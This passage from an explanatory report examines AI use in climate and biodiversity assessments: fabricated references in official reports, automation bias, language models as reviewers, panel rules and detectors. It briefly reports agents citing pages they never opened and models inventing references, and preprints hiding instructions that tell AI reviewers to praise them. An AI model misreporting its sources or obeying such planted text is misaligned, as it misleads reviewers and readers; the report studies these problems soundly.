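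These cases show that reviewers miss fabricated references, but not what share they miss. Estimating that share would require knowing how many fabricated references reviewers caught before publication, and rejected papers usually stay private. Conference reviewers concentrate on the argument and experiments, whereas the IPCC has chapter scientists who check references. An assessment's checks may therefore catch fabricated references much more often than NeurIPS reviewers did.

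### Official reports that outsiders corrected

In several official and commercial reports, it was outsiders who exposed the false references after publication:

| Report | Published | Who noticed | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank report on obesity in South Asia | March 2025 | A university researcher, then Retraction Watch | December 2025 |
| US "Make America Healthy Again" report | May 2025 | Journalists at NOTUS | A week later |
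| Deloitte report for the Australian government | July 2025 | A university researcher | August 2025 |
| KPMG report on AI agents | October 2025 | GPTZero | By June 2026 |

The World Bank case is the closest to an intergovernmental assessment. According to Retraction Watch's *World Bank report ‘removed for review’ of nonexistent references* (2025), Muhammad Azam of Government College University Lahore saw the report in a WhatsApp group for sports science research. A member had mentioned that it cited publications Azam knew to be suspect, so he looked more closely. Retraction Watch then checked 148 references to academic articles and found that 14 of the articles didn't exist. It also checked 32 of the 218 other references and could not find or verify at least 14.

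The World Bank removed the report for review and promised to republish it with a note on any corrections. It did not answer a question about how it had reviewed the report before publication. The authors did not explain the false references, so it is unclear whether a language model produced them.

A commission led by the US health secretary produced the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. NOTUS, a Washington news site, found that seven of the studies cited in the report did not appear to exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist named as the author of one of them, told NOTUS that she had not written it. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version.

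Deloitte's Australian report was about the system that penalizes people on welfare benefits. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a law professor there with a book that seemed outside the professor's field, and the book turned out not to exist. Deloitte also had to remove an invented quotation from a court judgment, and it disclosed in the corrected version that it had used a language model.

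Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee. iAfrica reports a refund of $290,000 out of $440,000, but the fee was 440,000 Australian dollars, then worth about 290,000 US dollars. iAfrica may have mistaken the converted fee for the refund. If so, it attached a real number to the wrong quantity, an error language models also make when extracting data.

Scroll.in reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, admitted that two of its 2025 threat reports contained false sources generated by AI. In one of them, German researchers found errors in 26 of the 492 footnotes. Bhattacharya describes in *Five times AI hallucinations embarrassed governments* how South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy 17 days after publishing it because the draft cited fake research. The minister responsible thought the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without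 verifying them.

GPTZero found that only 5 of the 45 citations in KPMG's report were accurate, according to OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026). In November 2026, Accenture faced accusations that a research paper contained as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies, according to Cawley's *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (2026).

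People often notice a faulty reference because it involves their own work or a colleague's. Nature (2026) reports that the researcher Guillaume Cabanac became suspicious of a reference that resembled one of his own preprints but named the wrong journal. Keyes knew which papers she had written, and Rudge knew a colleague's field. IPCC review may be relatively good at catching this kind of error, because many reviewers have written papers that the chapters cite. This advantage doesn't extend to references that name someone outside the review.

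These cases can't show how often official reports contain false references, because journalists cover the failures and nobody reports the references that editors remove. Most of the reports also had much less outside review than an IPCC assessment.

### When people defer to the machine

Checking a model's work is different from checking a colleague's because people may trust the model too much, a tendency researchers call automation bias. In the formula, this bias lowers d, the share of checked errors that people recognize.

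Experts can be much less accurate when an AI system's suggestion is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The drop was smaller but still large for the most experienced radiologists, from 82% to 46%.

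An assessment author has more time than a radiologist and can open the source. But the draft may be fluent and have a citation after every sentence, which leaves the author with little indication of which claims to check.

If reviewers trust a model's draft too much, it can start with fewer errors than a human draft and end up with more. Suppose people write 1,200 statements with 5% wrong, and reviewers check them all and catch 70% of the errors, leaving 18. A model writes the same number with only 3% wrong, but reviewers trust the draft and catch 35% of the errors, leaving about 23 of the original 36. These rates are hypothetical, but they show why a lower error rate in the first draft doesn't guarantee a better final text.

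Evidence from medical reviews is more encouraging. In *AI-Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model* (2025), Gartlehner and colleagues compared data extraction by the language model Claude, verified by a person, with extraction done entirely by people. The comparison covered 63 studies for six reviews. Accuracy was 91% with Claude and 89% without it, and major errors affected 2.5% of the data with Claude and 2.7% without it. Using Claude saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

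Reviewers' deference to Claude evidently didn't ruin the results there. They could check its answers to a defined list of items against the original paper, which is much easier than verifying a narrative chapter. Even so, missing data was the most common error with both methods, and reviewers can more easily check a reported number than notice a missing one.

The time saved also depends on how much people verify. Suppose a model saves 40 hours of drafting on a chapter with 1,200 statements. Checking each statement against its sources for five minutes would take 100 hours. People who write a chapter themselves may already have done much of that reading, so much of the apparent saving could come from skipping the check.

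### Language models as reviewers

Language models can also review a draft, and unlike people they can check every statement. In an early test, reported in *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) planted one error in each of 13 computer science papers, and GPT-4 found seven. That is a larger share than the *BMJ* reviewers found, but the papers were short and the errors different, so the comparison is weak evidence of which reviewer is better.

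Real errors in full papers were much harder to detect. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son et al., 2025) tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error. Some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had recorded, but an author would still have had to read through a long list of mostly unhelpful flags.

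The flags from a later system were far more useful. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, in published AI papers. Experts examined 316 of the problems it reported and confirmed that 263 (83%) were mistakes. This precision rate doesn't measure how many mistakes the system missed.

Today's models are stronger than any of these. They can usually tell sound citations from unsound ones when given the right passage, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues found. In Zyskind's test, the models caught most of their own false claims when they checked the cited papers separately.

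A model can help most by directing people to the right statements. Suppose a checker flags 90% of wrong statements and 10% of sound ones. In the chapter with 60 errors, it flags 54 errors and 114 sound statements, 168 in all. A person then checks the flagged statements and recognizes 70% of the errors among them:

| Who checks the chapter | Statements a person checks | Errors that survive (of 60) |
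|---|---|---|
| A person, using a random sample | 168 | 54 |
| A person, using the model's flags | 168 | 22 |
| The model alone, deleting everything it flags | 0 | 6, but the chapter loses 114 sound statements |

For the same amount of reading, the person catches about six errors with a random sample and 38 with the model's flags. The advantage shrinks if the checker tends to miss the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote the draft. If it flagged only half of the errors, 39 would remain. People might also treat every unflagged statement as verified and not look for the errors that the checker missed.

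Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments on a wide range of tasks and found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than both when people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This may be because people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

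*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), by McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, reports on a task closer to reviewing. People and a model looked for errors in computer code, including many that the researchers had planted. Working together, they caught about as many errors as the model did alone, but reported fewer problems that did not exist. On an assessment team, a person working with a model might likewise help mainly by rejecting false alarms.

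None of these experiments used an assessment draft. A team could test one by planting a few dozen errors in a working copy of a chapter. Experts alone, a model alone, and experts with the model's flags would each review the copy, and the team would count the planted errors caught and the false alarms raised in each case. The team would also need to record every planted error so that none reached the real text.

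### Which failures a reader can see

The failures differ in how much work it takes to notice them. This table runs from the easiest to the hardest:

| Failure | What a reader must do to notice it | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | Look up the reference | Many pass journal and conference review, but the share caught is unknown |
| Overgeneralization | Compare the sentence with the study's methods and results | How often models do it, but not how often expert reviewers notice |
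| Unsupported citation | Find and read the relevant part of the source | About 8% of quotations in medical publications are seriously wrong |
| Too much certainty | Weigh all the evidence behind the finding | How models' confidence ratings compare with experts', but not how often reviewers correct a draft |
| False consensus | Read several studies and know how they disagree | How often models miss conflicts, but not how often reviewers do |
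| Missing studies | Repeat the search or already know the studies | How many studies searches miss, but not how many reviewers restore |
| Concealed steps | Inspect the tool's records | How often some agents cite pages they did not open, but not how often reviewers find out |

The order is inferred from the work involved. No experiment described here has planted all seven failures in one draft and compared how often the same reviewers found each. Most existing measurements count the errors that models make or that reach print, not the errors that reviewers catch.

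Two results indirectly support parts of the order. The *BMJ* reviewers often missed errors about a study's context, and missing data was the most common error in the extraction trial, even after a person had checked the extractions. Both results fit the idea that people notice errors in a text more easily than omissions.

Which errors are easiest to catch also depends on the reader. A fabricated reference is obvious to its supposed author but may look normal to anyone else. An expert may notice at once that a chapter omits a well-known paper. Fowler noticed the missing glacier studies, which would have given the chapter's authors good reason to doubt the 2035 date if they had read them. But a Brazilian agency's report on cassava and drought could remain missing through every round of review if none of the reviewers has heard of it.

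## What the panels' rules allow, and which failures they address

Expert review can't catch every failure, and assessment bodies have begun to set rules for how authors use AI. Some rules ban particular uses. Others let authors choose their tools but hold them responsible for the results.

### The note for the IPCC's Cities report

The Working Group co-chairs and their technical support units wrote a guidance note on AI specifically for the Special Report on Climate Change and Cities. The IPCC's background paper describes the note's October 2025 version.

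Authors are fully responsible for the text they deliver, and they should not use AI to write assessment text, draw scientific conclusions, create summaries or develop figures. They may use it to search for papers, translate or organize datasets if they document the use and verify the results. The note's table, which color-codes each use as permitted, prohibited or acceptable with caution, also covers tasks such as refining text, brainstorming and writing code. Each chapter team must declare its AI use on a form. The technical support units are to check everything authors submit for plagiarism and signs of AI use.

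The co-chairs have revised the note in response to authors' comments. They could do this fairly quickly because the IPCC's procedures allow author teams and technical support units to choose many of their own methods. But the note applies only to the Cities report, not to the three main volumes of the seventh assessment.

### UNEP and IPBES

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) was stricter with its seventh Global Environment Outlook. Under its guidance, drafted in 2023, the contributing experts had to produce all the text, research and graphics themselves, and could not put AI-generated text directly into a manuscript. Any use of generative AI needed UNEP's approval in advance and had to be disclosed in each publication. UNEP also advised limiting audio and video recordings, in case somebody used them to create avatars impersonating its experts.

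IPBES puts more weight on the author's responsibility. *Use of AI*, its guidance page for assessment authors, says they should be able to explain and defend everything in the assessment. The page warns about invented results and fake references, and refers authors to a code of practice that covers common uses. In their conference talk, Krug and Ruch add that authors should document their use of AI well enough for someone else to verify it independently.

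IPBES also warns that a company may train its models on whatever authors paste into them, which could breach the confidentiality of a draft. Checking each citation against its source is one of the most useful things a model can do for an assessment, but it requires giving the model the draft. A team could avoid the problem by running an open model on its own computers.

### Rules for medical reviews

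RAISE (Responsible Use of AI in Evidence Synthesis) is a set of recommendations for people who write, publish or fund reviews, or build tools for them. Cochrane endorsed its aims in the 2025 joint statement with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which sets standards for environmental reviews. RAISE may therefore reach climate and biodiversity assessments through the reviews they cite.

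Under the joint statement, reviewers may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigor of the review. They remain responsible for the result, and they must report any AI that makes or suggests a judgment, such as whether to include a study. Reviewers therefore need evidence that a tool works for their task, whereas under the Cities note, whether AI may be used depends mainly on what the task is.

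The 2014 edition of WHO's handbook for guideline development requires the organization's guideline panels to use systematic reviews and GRADE ratings. An internal committee examines the plan before work begins and the guideline before publication. The handbook predates ChatGPT and doesn't cover language models, but its rules apply however the reviewers do the work, so they give some protection against a model's errors. In 2024 WHO published separate guidance on large generative models in health, which warns of false or incomplete output and of people trusting it too much. That guidance is addressed mainly to governments, developers and health services.

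### What the IPCC asked its workshop

Governments approved two workshops on methods in February 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). The workshops ran side by side in Reading from 10 to 12 February 2026. The Workshop on Methods of Assessment covered AI, systematic reviews and evaluations of past policies, and the other covered Indigenous, local and practitioner knowledge.

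The background paper for the workshops has little formal standing, because nobody reviewed it and each section gives only the views of the people who wrote it. Its list of things AI "cannot do" is therefore not an IPCC position, although people might easily quote it as one.

The paper is more useful for the questions it raises: which tasks are mostly repetitive pattern-finding and which need judgment, how much checking assessment authors have time to do, and how to stop people from accepting AI output by default when they are short of time. Another worry is that judgment could shift from subject experts to whichever authors are most comfortable with the tools.

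Some of the questions concern problems that careful authors could not solve alone. If a company withdraws a model halfway through an assessment, nobody can repeat in 2029 a search that used it in 2026. People might also write papers designed to fool screening software. Something similar has already happened in peer review. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 preprints with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them.

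Both workshops produced recommendations, according to the University of Reading, which hosted them. The report that the IPCC (2026) published in June covers only the workshop on diverse knowledge, so it doesn't include the AI recommendations. According to its preface, such recommendations take effect only if author teams, technical support units, the elected scientific leadership or governments adopt them. The co-chairs of the Cities report plan to use the AI recommendations where they can, which may be the quickest way for those recommendations to affect an assessment.

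### Why one policy for the whole IPCC is difficult

A rule in the IPCC's Principles and Procedures would bind every report, but only governments can change that document. They almost always decide by consensus, so a few determined objectors can block a change that most governments want.

The IPCC last made major revisions to its rules in 2010–2011, and a review is overdue. Templeton and Wilkins (2026), in *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, report that governments discussed the review in Bangkok in March 2026. AI was one of 12 topics that the IPCC's leadership had put forward. Kenya, Belgium, India and Brazil called for guidelines on its use. Russia insisted that authors should not treat AI as an authoritative source, while Iraq welcomed it as a way to save time.

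A guideline could probably satisfy all of these positions. The talks stalled over how to run the review. Some governments wanted a short, targeted review that would finish at the next session, but India and Saudi Arabia opposed a deadline and wanted every government's proposals considered. Governments also disagreed about whether and when to set up a task group. In the end they agreed only to consider the review at future sessions, "as appropriate".

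Governments discussed AI again in Addis Ababa in October. Carbon Brief reports that the chair suspended that session with the seventh assessment's budget and timeline unresolved. The resumed session in December was reserved for those two items (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). Governments agreed on a partial budget for 2027 and postponed the timeline decision again, according to Carbon Brief.

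Issuing guidance or changing practice would be easier than amending the procedures. The IPCC's legal officer told governments in Bangkok that they could deal with AI this way, Templeton and Wilkins report. The Cities note shows that co-chairs can issue such guidance themselves. But the Working Groups could then end up with different rules, although their authors often work on the same findings.

### What each rule catches

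The rules address very different failures:

| Rule | What it prevents, if authors follow it | What it only makes traceable | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities note: no AI drafting, conclusions or summaries | Fabricated references, false consensus and excess certainty that a model's draft would introduce | – | Studies that an AI search fails to find |
| Cities note: declaration for each chapter | Little directly | Which tools a team used, and for what | Which sentences or studies the tools affected |
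| UNEP: prior approval and disclosure | Uses that UNEP refuses | Uses that UNEP approves | Errors within approved uses |
| IPBES: authors must be able to defend everything | Claims that authors check and cannot support | Who is responsible | Omissions, and errors that look right to the authors |
| RAISE: justify and report the use of AI | Use of tools with no evidence that they work | The tool and its role in each judgment | Failures on topics unlike those in the tool's tests |
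| WHO: systematic reviews and GRADE | Some selective searching and unexplained certainty | The search and the reasons for each rating | Studies missing from the databases searched |

The Cities note restricts AI use most in drafting, where readers can compare the text with its sources. It restricts AI use less in searching, although readers can't tell from the text when a search has missed a source. An author could follow every rule and still write a careful paragraph that omits the Brazilian report on cassava because the AI search tool never found it.

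The note does require authors to document and verify AI searches, which could help a great deal if the record is detailed. If the declaration includes the query, the databases and the number of papers kept, a reviewer who sees maize, wheat and soy in the query might notice that cassava is missing, even without knowing of the report. If it only names the tool, the reviewer learns almost nothing. A form for a whole chapter is also a poor place for such detail, because a chapter may depend on dozens of searches.

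None of these rules stops errors already in the published papers. The IPCC's background paper notes that the research behind its assessments increasingly relies on AI, and the IPCC's rules don't bind the people who write those papers. Suppose a journal publishes a review in which a language model has presented a disputed result as settled. An IPCC author who reads the review, cites it accurately and declares no AI use has followed the rules, but the assessment now repeats the false consensus.

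WHO panels have some protection against this because their review teams extract results from the original trials and judge each trial's risk of bias. A fabricated reference in a trial's introduction wouldn't change the pooled result. An IPCC chapter that relies on other people's reviews is more exposed, and its authors could reduce the risk by checking their most important findings against the original studies.

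### How far declarations can be trusted

A declaration works only if authors know what they used and are willing to report it. IPBES points out that many ordinary spelling checkers now use AI, so authors may not know they have used it. They may also be reluctant to report a use that invites extra scrutiny or breaks a rule.

Many journals have asked authors to declare AI use, with poor results. The American Association for Cancer Research requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit a paper. It ran a detector on submissions to its ten journals and found probable AI text in 23% of the abstracts from 2024. Fewer than a quarter of authors had disclosed using AI, according to a report in *Nature* in September 2025. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu compared journals that had AI policies, most of them requiring disclosure, with journals that had none, and found no significant difference in how fast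 AI-assisted writing grew.

The effect of a ban can also fade. In late 2023, the same cancer association barred its peer reviewers from using language models. The amount of AI text its detector found in reviews fell by half, then more than doubled by early 2024.

Assessment authors may be more careful, because there are far fewer of them, they work with the same colleagues for years, and the technical support units can ask them questions. But a chapter's declaration has to combine reports from a whole team. If each of 15 authors independently has a 90% chance of reporting everything, the declaration will be complete only about 21% of the time (0.9^15).

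### What AI-text detectors detect

A detector estimates whether a model wrote a passage, not whether the passage is true. If an author rewords a false claim from a chatbot, a detector will probably pass it. The claim that the Himalayan glaciers would vanish by 2035 would also have passed, because people wrote it.

Early detectors were unreliable even at identifying AI-written text. OpenAI released one in January 2023 and withdrew it after six months. It caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. If a technical support unit had run it on 1,000 passages, 100 of them written by a model, it would have flagged 26 of those and 81 of the 900 written by people, so about three in four flags would have been wrong.

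The detectors also made more errors on writing by non-native English speakers. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average the detectors labeled 61% of the essays as AI-written, but they made few such mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. When the team had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share flagged fell to 12%.

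Detectors have improved since then. In a 2025 working paper, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that Pangram, the best detector they tested, had error rates close to zero on most kinds of text. If that holds for assessment prose, a technical support unit could use a detector to decide where to ask questions. A detector's result would still be a weak basis for accusing an author, especially since the Cities note permits some uses, such as translation, that leave AI-written words in the text.

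### The case for restriction

People who favor tight limits worry about the IPCC's authority, even if they accept that models are often useful. That authority depends on governments believing that identifiable experts weighed the evidence and can defend what they wrote. The IPCC's background paper warns that invented claims, or findings that nobody can trace to their sources, could lead governments and the public to lose trust in the IPCC.

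A fabricated reference is more serious when governments approve findings by consensus, because a delegation that disliked a finding could point to one elsewhere in the chapter and demand that the finding be reopened. The glacier error alone led to an outside investigation of the IPCC's procedures. A ban on AI drafting is also easier to explain than a policy of careful use, which requires governments to trust that authors were careful.

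Restricting AI use also has drawbacks. According to the same background paper, the literature is physically impossible to review by manual methods alone, so authors who avoid AI will miss studies too. A ban that people quietly ignore may be worse than a permissive rule, because authors who break it have a reason to hide their AI use from the colleagues who could check it.

### Use with documented checks

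Al Khourdajie's 2025 essay supports using AI in assessments under documented human checks. It distinguishes addressable limitations, which better tools and practices could reduce, from inherent ones, which come from how the technology works. A rule about an addressable limitation should state what test a tool must pass and when to revisit the question, while a lasting ban makes more sense for an inherent one.

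The IPCC's background paper classifies everything on its list of things AI cannot do as inherent, but several items look addressable. The paper says a model trained on literature from before 2020 can't meaningfully assess a phenomenon first observed in 2024. Retrieval can give the model the new papers, and researchers can test how well it then reasons about them. The paper also says the same query may give different results after a company updates its model. A team can avoid this by keeping a fixed copy of an open model, though the team still may not be able to explain why the model selected a particular paper.

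Other limits would remain no matter how good the models became. Authors have to decide what an assessment covers and emphasizes, and these choices involve values. A model could suggest a choice, but it would have less legitimacy than one that people from many countries had argued over. Legitimacy is also part of the case for reserving confidence ratings for authors.

The main weakness of documented checks is that authors may not have time to do them. If they can't compare each sentence with its source, a rule requiring verification will lead them to record checks they didn't make. A rule that avoids this would limit AI output to what the team can check, or require authors to state which parts they checked.

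### The burden on authors who work in a second language

IPCC authors draft almost entirely in English, so a ban on AI writing tools burdens some of them much more than others. In 2023 Tatsuya Amano and colleagues published a survey of 908 environmental scientists in eight countries. Non-native English speakers, especially early in their careers, needed much more time to read and write papers in English. They were also about 2.5 times as likely to report that a journal had rejected their work because of the writing. A wealthy institute can pay an editor, but many authors don't have that help.

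UNEP's guidance listed better inclusion of non-native English speakers among the strengths of AI tools, but its requirement that experts draft all the text themselves limits how far those speakers can benefit. An author in Brazil might read the evidence, write a paragraph in Portuguese and have a model translate it. The author would have done all the scientific work, but the model would have chosen every English word. The Cities note permits translation with verification, while UNEP's ban on generated text seems to rule it out unless UNEP made an exception.

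Equity is also a reason for caution. The best tools can be expensive, so a permissive rule may help well-funded authors most. Translation can change the strength of a claim, and the authors who need it may be least able to notice the change.

A reasonable compromise would treat language help separately from drafting. Authors could use a model to translate or polish their own text if they kept the original, and for important findings, a colleague fluent in both languages could compare the two versions. The original would also protect the author if a detector flagged the English version.
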